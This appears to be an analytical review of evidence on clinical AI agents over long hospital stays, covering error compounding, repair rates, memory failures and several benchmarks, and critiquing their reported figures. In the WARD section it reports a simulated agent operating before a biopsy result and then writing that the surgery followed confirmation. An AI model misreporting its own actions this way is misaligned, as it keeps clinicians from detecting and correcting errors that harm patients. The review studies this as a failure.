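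A model for delirium, a sudden state of confusion common in older patients, has a better record. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Each day the model scores patients aged 60 or over outside intensive care, using laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments and words in the clinical notes. The staff's list highlights high-risk patients, which helps a specialist team decide whom to examine first with the Confusion Assessment Method, a structured bedside test.

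In November 2026 *JAMA Network Open* published results from a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside, which ran the model live without retraining it. Yesil (2026) summarised them in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*.

| | Past records, first hospital | Live, first hospital | Live, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 4,638 | 19,615 | 9,020 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
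| Flagged patients found to have delirium | 14% | 19% | 26% |

The second hospital's patients were older and differed in ethnicity, length of stay and rates of dementia, so the small drop from 0.94 to 0.91 is impressive. But both hospitals belong to one health system, where staff may record things in similar ways, so a hospital with different software and recording habits would be a harder test.

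The model also did better on live patients than on past records, which is odd. The choice of whom to examine may explain part of this. Every admission in the earlier test had a bedside assessment, but in live use staff relied on the model's score to decide whom to assess. Over the 13 months they examined patients in 3,031 admissions and found delirium in 519. The published accuracy figures imply about 540 cases among all 19,615 admissions. That is very close to 519, so the team probably counted unexamined patients as free of delirium. If so, a patient with delirium whom the model rated as low risk and nobody examined would have counted as a correct prediction. The model could then be catching well below the reported 83% of cases. If Morningside's staff also chose patients by score, its result has the same weakness.

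Any AI system that directs staff attention can create this problem, because people find more of whatever they look for. A hospital can avoid it by also examining a random sample of low-risk patients.

The model still seems to have been useful. In a 13-month period before Mount Sinai introduced any version of it, the team examined patients in 3,992 admissions and found 184 cases. With the model, they found 519 cases in fewer admissions. At Morningside, the monthly detection rate rose from 9.23% to 19.59%. Yesil describes this as catching twice as many cases. But at the first hospital the rate was a share of the patients examined, so it can double just because staff examine patients who are more likely to have the condition. Yesil also notes that the Morningside study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

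### What happens to the alerts

About three in four of the patients flagged at Morningside turned out not to have delirium, and Yesil warns that so many false alarms could tire staff. The burden depends on who has to respond. The first hospital's figures imply around 2,350 flagged admissions in 13 months, or about six a day, roughly one of them a real case. A dedicated team can manage six bedside tests a day, but Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals have no such team. In those hospitals, ward nurses would have to do the tests, and they already respond to alerts from other systems.

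The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, tried to describe that wider workload in *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026). It opens with a 12-hour night shift worked by "Susan", a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. She is checking one patient when a remote "virtual nurse" sends her to another who might fall. Later she checks a third patient's AI-written summaries and AI-generated orders for errors and suggests corrections. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

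Wells and Park drew up their list of tools from focus groups with nurses and from industry and news sources, then refined it in a workshop. These methods can uncover problems that a technical test would miss, but they cannot show how common the problems are. The report is also advocacy. Wells and Park call AI a marketing term and argue that hospitals are introducing these tools haphazardly, so the night they describe for their composite nurse is more likely to be bad than average.

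Even so, Susan's shift shows a gap in how developers test these systems. The delirium study counts one model's false alarms, and a test of an order-writing agent might count its wrong orders. Neither measures whether a nurse who has just answered one system's alert will catch another system's mistake. Wells and Park report that nurses often receive no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. In the invented heart failure admission, a nurse might approve too much diuretic because she assumes the agent, or the doctor, has already checked the patient's weight.

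### Which results carried over

The delirium model could still rank patients by risk in live use and then at a second hospital, though how well is somewhat uncertain. Epic's sepsis model, which also ranked patients by risk, lost much of its accuracy at Michigan. The delirium team trained its model on standardised bedside tests and kept it within one health system, while Epic sold one model to many hospitals. Either difference might explain the contrast, but two models are too few to tell which does. A good result on past records therefore justifies testing a model silently at a new hospital, but not assuming that it works there.

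Success in simulated conversations carried over to real people much less well. The chatbots appeared more helpful with simulated participants than they were with real ones, and the simulations did little to predict which scenarios would go wrong. Richer simulated patients can reveal new weaknesses, as Matos and colleagues found with communication style, but realism alone does not establish how often those weaknesses will affect real patients.

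For the heart failure agent, this suggests trusting some simulated results more than others. If it reliably notices contradictions between the recorded weight and the nurse's note in replayed records, it has a fair chance of noticing them in live records with the same layout. If it scores well at asking simulated patients about missed tablets, its developers should repeat the test with people before relying on the score. A simulated estimate of how many patients it will harm has the least support, because none of these comparisons involved a system that chose treatments and then dealt with the consequences.

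## Whether errors build up over a shift or a stay

If an agent gets 99.5% of its decisions right and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets through all 144 half-hour windows of a 72-hour stay without a mistake is 0.995^144, or 49%. At 99.9%, the chance is 87%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps an agent can complete without a mistake, with probability s, is:

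H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The 99.5% agent has a 50% chance of working for 138 windows, or 69 hours, without an error. The 99.9% agent has the same chance of working for 693 windows, or about two weeks. Small gains in accuracy therefore let an agent work much longer without an error, but the accuracy needed is very high if mistakes are dangerous. A 99% chance of an error-free 72-hour stay requires 99.993% accuracy in each window.

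### Repair matters as much as accuracy

The formula treats the first mistake as the end of the run. On a ward, people and software put many mistakes right. A nurse weighs the patient again, a pharmacist queries a dose, or the agent rereads the record and changes its mind. Let e be the chance that an agent with a correct picture of the patient goes wrong in a given window, and r the chance that somebody or something corrects an existing mistake in a given window. Over a long run, the share of time the agent spends in error settles at:

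e / (e + r)

The same arithmetic can limit a simulator's drift away from real patients. With e at 0.5%, an agent spends 2% of its time in error if r is 25%, and 33% if r is 1%. Both agents have a 51% chance of making at least one mistake during the stay, but a mistake lasts 1/r windows on average, which is two hours for the first agent and 50 hours for the second.

| Time since the start | Share in error, r = 25% | Share in error, r = 1% |
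|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| 24 hours | 2.0% | 17% |
| 72 hours | 2.0% | 30% |
| Long run | 2.0% | 33% |

The long-run share depends only on the ratio of r to e, so doubling the repair rate has the same effect as halving the error rate. For the heart failure agent in the invented admission, a rule that staff reweigh the patient every morning might help more than a better model, because even a better model would calculate from 80 kg until somebody replaced the figure.

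The table also shows why short tests can mislead. After six hours the two agents look fairly similar, but after three days one of them is wrong about nearly a third of its patients. Its results get steadily worse even though its chance of making a new mistake never changes, so a falling score does not prove that an agent deteriorates as it works. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) similarly notes that the number of runs still free of mistakes falls whether the error rate is constant or rising. To tell a constant rate from a rising one, testers have to measure how often runs with no mistakes so far go wrong at the next step.

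A dangerous dose can injure a patient before anyone corrects it, so time in error is not the same as harm. The formula also assumes that e and r stay constant, and research on long tasks gives reasons to doubt that either does.

### Whether one mistake makes the next more likely

A language model reads its own earlier output as part of its input, so mistakes in that output may lead it to make more. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, and named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

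The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the team rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone caused part of the decline. As the team added more mistakes to the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Larger models were no less susceptible to this effect, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were largely immune.

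Most new agents use models that reason in this way, so this kind of error compounding may matter less for them. But Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. A model that is unaffected by a past mistake may still not correct it, so it can add perfectly for the next hundred turns and still have the wrong total. Similarly, a clinical agent could do every dose calculation correctly but base them all on a wrong weight of 80 kg.

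In October 2026, Serval directly tested whether a model recovers from an error. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed a ledger one record at a time and had to write a running count of the records on each line. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's past answers so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each new record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

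The model was small and did not use reasoning, so a current clinical agent might well have spotted the jump. A more general limit is that the reminder behind the repair came from software that already had the right answer. Hospitals rarely have such a source, though a set of scales comes close. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reviewed 1,547 papers on long tasks and concluded that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it themselves without outside evidence. They also leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs. Until a theory can do so, developers have to measure e and r for each agent.

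Extra information can also cause errors. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record in the same ledger task, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. A list of the codes the model had already seen had the same effect, even though it was relevant to another part of the task. A hospital that adds more reminders to each prompt to help its agent could therefore raise both r and e.

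### Sudden failure on longer tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that as tasks grew longer, agents' success rates held fairly steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. They collected more than 3,100 runs in which agents used websites, operated computers, queried databases or controlled a simulated robot. They lengthened the tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. Web agents reached the drop after only a few added subtasks, while database agents reached it later. If every step carried the same independent risk, success would instead fall fastest at the beginning and then flatten, because each extra step would remove the same proportion of the remaining successes.

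Simple compounding does not produce a sudden drop, so the longer tasks must also have been harder in some other way. They needed more elaborate plans and required the agent to track more conditions. A language model that classified the failed runs found many planning mistakes and forgotten instructions, as well as accumulated errors of a kind familiar on a ward. In one database task, an agent failed to exclude deleted records from an early table that every later analysis reused.

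Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, so newer models will probably reach the drop later. The point where it occurs in an office task would not carry over to a hospital anyway. But if clinical agents fail as abruptly, good results over 12 hours would be poor evidence of how they would perform over 72.

### A six-hour shift in the emergency department

Asclepius, a system Yuan and colleagues published in September 2026, provides the most direct clinical evidence on decline during a run. The team first tested a baseline agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6 with clinical tools and a hand-written operating manual, on ten simulated six-hour shifts with 12 patients each. The judge gave it 4.39 out of 5 for diagnosis, 3.34 for timeliness and 2.94 for critical actions. The agent usually identified what was wrong but failed to finish treating it.

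One patient had atrial flutter, a fast and abnormal heart rhythm. The baseline agent recognised it and ordered a blood thinner and fluids, but nothing to slow the heart. The patient's heart rate rose from 135 to 153 and oxygen level fell from 95% to 86%.

To find out whether such lapses became more common, Yuan and colleagues counted patients whom the agent discharged, admitted or transferred after ordering at most one treatment. The manual told the agent to treat patients before moving them on. The share of departing patients who had received so little treatment rose from 16% in the first two hours to 57% in the last two.

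The team added three remedies:

- A second agent read the records of completed shifts and rewrote the manual. It did this ten times, using six of the ten groups of patients, and the team kept the version that scored best. The new manual included a checklist of treatments to go through before a patient left.
- A reference library listed drugs, doses and other treatments by condition, so that the agent could look them up.
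- Three helper agents each took over one recurring decision: which patient to see next, what the diagnosis was, and which treatments were missing. Each worked from its own short context.

| Version of the agent | Left after at most one treatment order, hours 0–2 | The same, hours 4–6 | Correct diagnosis but no treatment for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16% | 57% | 19% |
| With rewritten manual | 7% | 39% | 7% |
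| With reference library | 10% | 28% | 14% |
| With helper agents | 13% | 29% | 20% |
| With all three | 10% | 12% | 9% |

With all three remedies, the late rise almost disappeared. The average score for critical actions rose from 2.94 to 3.67 and for timeliness from 3.34 to 3.79, while the diagnosis score hardly changed. The gains were similar when four other language models regraded the two systems. The full system made about a fifth more calls to the model, so the improvement did not depend on a large increase in computing.

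The gains were smaller on the four groups of patients that had not been used to rewrite the manual. Critical actions still improved by 0.63 points, more than chance would easily explain. Timeliness improved by 0.31 and the overall score by 0.19, but both could have been due to chance. When the team kept the library and the helpers and changed only the manual, the overall score rose by 0.12 points across all ten groups and by 0.02 on the four new ones, and neither gain is distinguishable from zero.

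The fall from 57% to 12% also needs some caution. The figures pool all ten groups, six of which had shaped the manual, and Yuan and colleagues do not report the change separately for the other four. The new checklist targets the behaviour they counted. A hospital would welcome that, but it makes the count weaker evidence of whether the agent stayed reliable in other respects.

### Elapsed time, the queue or the end of the shift

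The baseline agent's decline has at least three possible causes. Its context filled up as the hours passed, so it may have followed the manual less closely. More patients were waiting, so it may have hurried. The decline may also reflect the end of the shift, since patients who arrived late had little time left to receive treatment.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the task did not become harder in a way that could explain the result. Both versions of the agent saw the same 12 patients in the same order, so a change in the patients or the queue would have affected both. Their comparison shows that the decline was avoidable, since one version declined on these patients and the other barely did.

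The comparison does not establish why the baseline declined. The two systems had the same arrivals but not necessarily the same queue. If the baseline undertreated a patient and she collapsed, the emergency would delay everyone else's care. By hour four, its department could have been in a worse state than Asclepius's. The helper agents may also have made the full system better at handling a queue without making it better at working for longer.

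This rate could also rise without any change in the quality of care if more patients with minor problems left towards the end of the shift, because some of them may need only one treatment, or none. The early and late figures together cover at most 120 departures, from one run of each shift.

Fairly simple experiments could separate the causes. Testers could replace the agent at hour four with a fresh copy that has read only a short summary of the patients. If the fresh copy treats them properly, the long context probably caused the decline. They could send the agent a single new patient at hour five, with nobody else waiting, to remove the pressure of the queue. They could also extend the shift to 12 hours. If the agent then performed normally in hours four to six and declined just before hour 12, the cause would be the approaching end of the shift.

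The cause of the decline matters for the heart failure agent, which would follow one patient for 72 hours. If long contexts cause it, performance could be much worse after three days than after six hours. If queues cause it, an agent with one patient might not decline at all, although an agent responsible for a whole ward would. If the end of the run causes it, the danger would be mostly around discharge.

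### Later decisions in real admissions

*CLINENV* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested longer periods of care by replaying 3,509 real admissions. It divided each admission into stages, each ending when the original doctors made a decision, such as starting a drug or carrying out a procedure. Before making its own choice, the model could question four other agents for information from the patient, the nurses, the laboratory and past admissions. Software then compared the model's choice with what the doctors had done. A score of 1 meant complete agreement, and choosing a similar drug earned partial credit.

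GPT-5.4 was the best of the seven models. It scored 0.51 for diagnosis but only 0.17 for management decisions. Its score fell from 0.21 at the first management stage to less than 0.03 by the fourth. The other models' scores also fell towards zero.

The model's earlier treatment errors cannot have caused this fall, although it looks like a build-up of errors. Before each new stage, the software replaced the model's earlier decisions with what the doctors had actually done. If GPT-5.4 chose the wrong drug at the first stage, the right one was already on the chart when the second stage began. The patient's test results were also fixed, as they are in any record replay, so a wrong dose could not make the next decision harder.

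Lu and colleagues conclude that models reason less well as the record grows. They note that GPT-5.4 went from about four questions per stage to more than 50, while the share of relevant facts it uncovered stayed at around 45%. Their software may have contributed to the rise in questions, because it kept the earlier questions and answers in the model's context but deleted the points at which the model had submitted a decision. By the fourth stage, the context contained many questions and no example of the model stopping. Each stage was also limited to 60 turns, so an average of over 50 questions suggests that some runs may have ended before the model submitted a decision.

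Another difficulty is that the first and fourth stages come from different sets of patients. Every admission with a management decision contributes to the first point on the curve, but only long or complicated ones contribute to the fourth. The published totals imply that at most about 1,250 of the 3,509 admissions had four or more stages of any kind. Patients who reached a fourth stage may have been harder to treat from the start. The type of decision may also have changed between stages, which matters because GPT-5.4 agreed with the doctors much more often on procedures (0.38) than on drugs (0.10). Lu and colleagues could partly check this by redrawing the curve with only the admissions that reached a fourth stage.

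*Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) uses a cleaner design, though it tests models that forecast patients' conditions rather than treat them. It fed each model's predictions back to it for eight steps, with the same patients at every step. The best model's error rose by 21%, but it kept nearly all of its advantage over a simple forecast that repeats the last known value. Errors also accumulated in two other strong models, which lost about a third of their advantage.

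The scores in the test by Lu and colleagues also measure agreement with past doctors, which is different from good care. One of their examples is a woman with chest pain and anaemia. Her doctors first looked inside her stomach with a camera, then started iron tablets, and later gave her tramadol for rib pain. The first two decisions follow fairly directly from her illness. Several painkillers might have been reasonable for the rib pain, but a model that chose anything other than tramadol would lose marks. If later decisions more often have several reasonable answers, scores will fall even when the model's advice remains sound.

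Scoring agents by their agreement with the original doctors can also reward mistakes. In the invented admission, suppose the doctors believed the false weight and raised the diuretic. An agent that found the nurse's note and correctly advised a lower dose would score poorly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can count a reasonable alternative as a miss. They argue that comparing models on the same cases is still fair, and that is a sensible use of the test. Using it to measure decline over a stay is harder to justify, because the cases and decisions change from one stage to the next.

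### Carrying the model's own answers forward

*ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on patient cases that run from arrival to discharge. Each case is divided into "courses", each covering a change in the patient's condition. The 5,804 English cases average 5.11 courses, and the 1,275 Chinese cases average 3.42. In one version of the test, the model receives the correct answers to all earlier tasks before it attempts the next. In the other, it continues from its own answers, so its mistakes can carry over into later tasks.

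On the English cases, three models' average scores fell by 9 to 14 percentage points when the models had to use their own earlier answers. On the Chinese cases, three models' scores rose by 1 to 4 points. Hou and colleagues suggest that errors had more opportunity to spread in the longer English cases, while the models' earlier answers provided useful clues in the shorter Chinese ones.

The results do not support that explanation very well. The first task is to choose a hospital department, so no earlier mistakes can affect it. Yet on this task Mixtral-8x22B dropped from 60% to 47% in the English cases, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 54% to 64% in the Chinese ones. A more likely reason for these changes is that the second version used a random sample of only 100 cases, which may have been harder or easier than the full set.

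The scoring could also create or hide the decline that the test was meant to detect. After a model made any error, Hou and colleagues marked all its later tasks in that case as invalid, to imitate the way errors cascade. If invalid tasks scored zero, the rule itself would lower the later scores. If the average excluded invalid tasks, the later scores would come mainly from cases that the model found easy. The published figures suggest that the average excluded at least some of them. Mixtral chose the right department in 47% of cases but scored 69% for justifying its diagnosis, which would be impossible if every case with a wrong department had scored zero for justification.

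Across languages, all six models did worse on the final diagnosis, which depends on everything that came before, when they worked from their own answers. The drop ranged from 12 to 63 points. Errors may have built up, but the gap may also reflect the help that models received in the easier version, where the correct assessments from earlier courses could contain most of the final diagnosis. A developer who tests an agent on records written by competent doctors gives it similar help.

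Hou and colleagues also avoided the main problem with the falling curve from the replayed admissions by comparing early and late courses within cases of the same length (three courses in Chinese and six in English). As the case went on, most models became worse at choosing tests and treatments but better at assessing the patient's condition, apparently because they had more history to work with. An average over all skills can therefore hide a decline in the decisions most likely to cause harm.

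The models were mostly small or old. Hou and colleagues also excluded patients who died and, in the English reports, patients who did not improve, so the cases leave out the stays where accumulated errors would have mattered most.

### How often agents recover

None of these tests measures the repair rate r. The nearest clinical figures come from *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026), which presents a test called WARD. The test uses 40 patient histories covering 95 hospital stays. In one part, models read the record up to a certain point and identified the evidence that mattered, then did the same again at later points. The typical model of the 12 tested later identified 22% of the evidence it had earlier missed, and missed 38% of the evidence it had earlier identified correctly.

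The models could not see their previous answers, so these figures describe fresh readings of a growing record. They are discouraging for developers who hope to fix mistakes by restarting the agent, because a restart removes the agent's wrong conclusions but the new reading may miss something the earlier one found.

In the other part of the test, agents treated ten simulated patients step by step, and the simulation responded to their actions. If an agent attempted something too early, such as an operation before the biopsy result was back, the simulation blocked that step until the agent had dealt with whatever was missing. Four models eventually completed between 6% and 67% of these blocked steps, with a median of 41%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but in one case it resolved an early block, made the diagnosis and then took 31 more actions without getting further along the expected course of treatment.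 When Ding and colleagues raised the limit from 40 actions to 60, the agents completed no additional cases.

Some mistakes also reduce the chance that anyone will correct them. GPT-5.6 Terra carried out cancer surgery before the biopsy result was available. It then read the result, which confirmed cancer, and wrote that the surgery had followed the confirmation. A doctor who read that note at the next handoff would have no reason to question the order of events.

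Results like these suggest that r varies from one mistake to another. Agents and staff may fix some mistakes within an hour or two and never notice others. Suppose the heart failure agent makes a mistake in 0.5% of windows, and nine out of ten mistakes have a 25% chance of repair in each window, but nobody ever corrects the tenth. After 72 hours, about 2% of patients would have a mistake that would later be fixed, and about 7% would have a permanent one. At the end of a six-hour test, less than 1% would have a permanent mistake.

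Developers could measure this by planting mistakes in a simulated stay or a replayed record. For example, they could enter the false weight at hour two, add the nurse's note at hour 14, and record how long the agent keeps using 80 kg. Repeating the full 72-hour run with different kinds of mistakes would show which ones the agent corrects and which remain at discharge.

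## Whether context is lost or wrongly kept across hours and handoffs

Suppose a doctor reads the nurse's note at hour 16 of the invented admission, finds the reading from the emergency department's scales and corrects the admission weight from 80 kg to 84 kg. An agent that still gets the diuretic dose wrong on day three may have failed in one of three ways.

The agent could later lose the correction. If it writes a summary at hour 24 and leaves the correction out, the model may never receive it again. Context loss means that relevant earlier information no longer influences later decisions.

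The agent could also have the correction available and fail to act on it. On the second morning it concluded that the patient was gaining fluid despite treatment. The corrected weight shows that she had lost 1.5 kg, but in this case the agent would keep raising the dose. This error is known as anchoring, which means holding to an early impression of a patient after later evidence contradicts it.

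Or the agent could mistake an old value for the current one. By the third morning she weighs 80.5 kg, but a search of the record returns the 82.5 kg from the day before. Unlike the 80 kg from the clinic letter, that figure was correct when a nurse entered it.

Developers can tell these failures apart by reading the text the model received just before the bad decision. If the correction is missing, the agent lost it. If the correction is there but the model ignored it, the problem is probably anchoring. If the text contains yesterday's weight but not today's, the search went wrong.

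### Judging intensive care in hindsight

*RealICU*, published in May 2026, tests for such failures in 94 real intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital. Shen and colleagues chose about ten half-hour windows from each stay. At least two of five senior physicians labelled each window, knowing how the stay turned out, and the team kept the 930 windows on which the physicians agreed. For each window, the agent sees only the record up to that point.

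It has four tasks. It says whether the patient is improving, stable or deteriorating, names the acute problems, and recommends up to five actions for the next hour. It also has to avoid "red flags", actions that the physicians listed as dangerous for that patient at that time. The harmful recommendation rate is the per-stay share of harmful advice described earlier:

HRR = (1/|S|) · Σₛ [ Σₜ |Aₜ ∩ Rₜ| / Σₜ |Aₜ| ]

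Aₜ is the set of actions the agent recommends in window t of stay s, Rₜ is the set of red flags for that window, and S is the set of stays. If an agent makes 50 recommendations during a stay and 4 of them match red flags, the rate for that stay is 8%. Every patient counts equally, regardless of how long they stay.

After checking Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels against the physicians', the team also had it label 11,862 windows with the same hindsight, to cover whole stays more densely.

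### Four ways to supply the history

Shen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-235B with the full history, the current half hour alone, earlier windows found by a search, and a structured memory called ICU-Evo, which has five parts:

- **Working memory** holds the latest entries in full.
- **Trend memory** condenses vital signs and laboratory values into a simplified curve.
- **Critical-event memory** is a permanent log of turning points, such as a sudden drop in oxygen or a major treatment.
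- **Trajectory memory** contains a short account of the stay, extended every six hours.
- **Insight memory** holds hypotheses about this particular patient, with the evidence for and against each one.

The nurse's note about the clinic letter would first enter the working memory. It describes neither abnormal physiology nor a treatment, so the critical-event log might never include it. If the log left it out, the note would be lost after a few hours unless the six-hourly summary included it.

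The table gives the results for GPT-5.4. The first two columns of figures show how often at least one of the model's five suggestions matched the physicians' labels. The last column is a recalculation, explained below.

| History supplied | Found an acute problem | Made a useful recommendation | Harmful recommendations, as published | Harmful, from the five largest disease groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
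| Everything so far | 51.0% | 40.4% | 29.8% | 16.7% |
| Current half hour | 50.0% | 38.0% | 16.5% | 11.9% |
| Search results | 59.9% | 48.0% | 23.4% | 13.1% |
| ICU-Evo | 86.7% | 67.6% | 47.3% | 14.3% |

Supplying the full history helped GPT-5.4 very little. It made Gemini worse at recommending treatment, with useful recommendations in 25.9% of windows, compared with 39.5% when given only the current half hour. The full history included that half hour, so the extra material must have caused the drop. Too much material in the context may also have contributed to the late declines of the baseline agent in the Asclepius study and of the models that Lu and colleagues tested on replayed admissions.

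ICU-Evo's results suggest that agents don't necessarily get worse as the hours add up. It found an acute problem in about 80% of windows when using Gemini, even in stays of up to 1,800 hours (75 days). The other methods scored about 20 points lower. Few patients stay that long, and those who do may have problems that change slowly, which would make the late windows easier. Gemini also wrote the labels for this comparison, which could have raised its score, but GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the same labels.

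None of the systems was good at judging which way a patient's condition was heading. The best, ICU-Evo with Gemini, was right in 45.9% of windows. Patients were stable in 63% of windows, so a program that always answered "stable" would have been right more often, though it would have missed every deterioration. The heart failure agent has to make this kind of judgement each morning when it decides whether the diuretic is working.

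### Whether better memory doubled the harm

When GPT-5.4 used ICU-Evo instead of search, its published rate of harmful recommendations rose from 23.4% to 47.3%. Shen and colleagues conclude that an agent with a better memory gives more useful advice but also more dangerous advice. Of the 394 harmful recommendations they classified, 135 concerned blood pressure and 64 concerned fluids and diuretics. The agents tended to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the whole standard treatment before ruling out reasons against it.

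The 47.3% cannot be right if the team used its own formula. The five largest disease groups contain 77 of the 94 patients, and in those groups ICU-Evo's rates with GPT-5.4 ranged from 10.4% to 18.2%. Even if every recommendation for the other 17 patients had been harmful, the average over all 94 would be about 30%. The count of 394 also suggests a lower rate, because five recommendations per window would total 4,650, and 394 is about 8% of that.

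Weighted by number of patients, the five groups average 14.3% for ICU-Evo and 13.1% for search. On the larger dataset, the rates were 9.0% and 9.6%. The doubling is therefore probably a mistake in the published table. The other two models may show a real but smaller increase. On the larger dataset, Gemini's rate rose from 7.3% to 8.7% and Qwen's from 22.5% to 29.2%. The team ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

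Even the lower rates are high for an agent that advises continuously. If 9% of its recommendations were harmful, an agent making five every half hour would make about 65 harmful ones over three days. Staff would have to recognise and reject all of them, though many would presumably be repeats.

### Testing the anchoring claim

Shen and colleagues attribute many of the bad recommendations to anchoring and suspect the insight memory in particular. ICU-Evo kept about six hypotheses per patient. Most predicted that the patient would respond unusually to treatment, which could push the agent towards drastic measures when the current evidence was weak.

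The team tested this by removing one part of the memory at a time. Without the stored hypotheses, Qwen made a useful recommendation in 60.1% of windows, up from 52.6%, while Gemini's rate appeared to fall from 67.6% to 55.5%. Taken at face value, these results mean that the stored hypotheses mislead Qwen but help Gemini.

Neither result is convincing. Gemini's 67.6% is identical to GPT-5.4's score to three decimal places and is inconsistent with Gemini's own results by disease, which imply a score of about 55%. At 55%, removing the hypotheses would have made almost no difference. Qwen improved nearly as much, to 59.5%, when the team removed the log of critical events instead, so it may have performed better because it had less text to process. Its harmful recommendations also rose from 11.7% to 14.1% without the hypotheses, but they should have fallen if the hypotheses made its advice dangerous.

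One patient, a 55-year-old woman with bleeding around the brain, had dangerously high pressure inside her skull. ICU-Evo had stored the hypothesis that she would need "aggressive, anticipatory" treatment with mannitol or concentrated salt solution, which draw water out of the brain. By day eight her sodium had risen so far that routine use of either had become dangerous, but ICU-Evo recommended them anyway. The memory it was using did not include her sodium trend, which could have counted against the hypothesis. Anchoring and context loss may therefore have combined to cause the error.

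The example the team presents as anchoring is weaker. An adult with a congenital heart condition normally had an oxygen level of 85% to 93%, and the physicians had listed raising it above 95% as a red flag. ICU-Evo recommended a target of 88% to 92% and warned against giving too much oxygen. The scoring software, which matches phrases by similarity of meaning, counted this as a match for the red flag. The advice was close to the opposite of what the physicians had flagged, though it was still questionable because they had said to give oxygen only if the level fell below 85% or symptoms appeared.

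A direct test would give two copies of an agent the same record, including the corrected weight of 84 kg. One copy would also receive the earlier conclusion that the patient was gaining fluid despite treatment. If, over many runs, that copy chose higher diuretic doses than the other, the old conclusion would be the cause.

### Memories full of irrelevant material

Longer care also fills an agent's memory with irrelevant information. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MedMemoryBench*, using 20 invented patients with chronic diseases. Each patient had about 100 conversations with a simulated doctor over a year, and after every ten the team asked questions that depended on what the patient had said so far. A second version added about 200 conversations in which the patients asked general health questions or sought advice for relatives.

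All 13 methods of supplying the history did worse with the extra conversations. Letta, a system that keeps the most important facts permanently in view, fell from 51.2% to 41.6%. A-Mem, which stores linked notes, fell from 44.8% to 29.3%. A plain search for passages with similar meaning lost only 1.4 points, from 42.2% to 40.8%. The team calls this "memory saturation" and suggests that irrelevant conversations make the right entry harder to find and distort a system's choice of what to store.

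Giving the model the raw conversations worked best at first, at 51.6%, but fell to 38.8%. The drop may have happened simply because the team limited the model to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), while each patient's original conversations ran to about a million. By the end of the year, only about an eighth of them would fit, and the added conversations would have pushed out still more.

Depending on the memory system, between 60% and 92% of incorrect answers were stated confidently rather than reported as missing information. If an agent reports that a fact is missing, a nurse can supply it, but a confident wrong answer gives no one a reason to check.

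The patients were synthetic, and the gaps between conversations were far longer than those on a ward. A three-day admission has less time to build up clutter, but it produces data much faster, and staff often copy old notes forward. A record could easily contain three copies of a note that wrongly gives the patient's weight as 80 kg and only one entry correcting it.

### Old values mistaken for current ones

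*MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines why existing memory systems fail on real records. Its test, LEMMA-Bench, has 188 multiple-choice questions about 91 patients, each with at least eight hospital admissions. The records span 5.8 years on average.

The team sorted errors into outdated facts, missed facts and fabricated ones. Outdated facts were the largest category for seven of the eight systems, making up 54% to 80% of their errors. A model that read the long record directly answered about 70% of questions correctly. Outdated facts were involved in 55% of its errors, so it gave an outdated answer to about one question in six.

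In one case, AI systems had to report a patient's most recent partial thromboplastin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. The correct answer was 38.6 seconds. Three systems answered 102.8, a result from earlier in the same admission. For a patient on the blood thinner heparin, a clinician would often lower the dose based on the older result but raise it based on the current one.

A search engine that looks for relevant passages does not inherently favor the newest ones. If the question is about the patient's clotting or weight, every clotting test or weight in her record is relevant, however old. The agent therefore needs a separate rule for deciding which value still applies.

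Dates in the record help, but staff do not always write them down. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on the records of 335 patients, with an average of almost 20 hospital visits each, in *LongMedBench*. The models used explicit timestamps well but struggled to work out from indirect clues when something happened. The nurse's note in the invented admission gives such a clue when it refers to "the first weight in the record" without a time or a number.

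In the same study, search and memory systems made models better at retrieving information, but the quality of their clinical decisions depended heavily on what was in the immediate context. An agent could correctly answer a question about the admission weight and still ignore it when choosing a dose, unless its harness included the weight in the model's context at that moment.

### Facts that survive without their context

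Summaries can keep a number but omit the reason to doubt it. Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) tested this in *ClinTraceBench*, using synthetic dialogues based on real patients' records. They inserted a sentence in which a doctor linked a test result to a diagnosis, then had two memory systems and a summariser process the dialogue. They then asked four language models whether the doctor had made the link.

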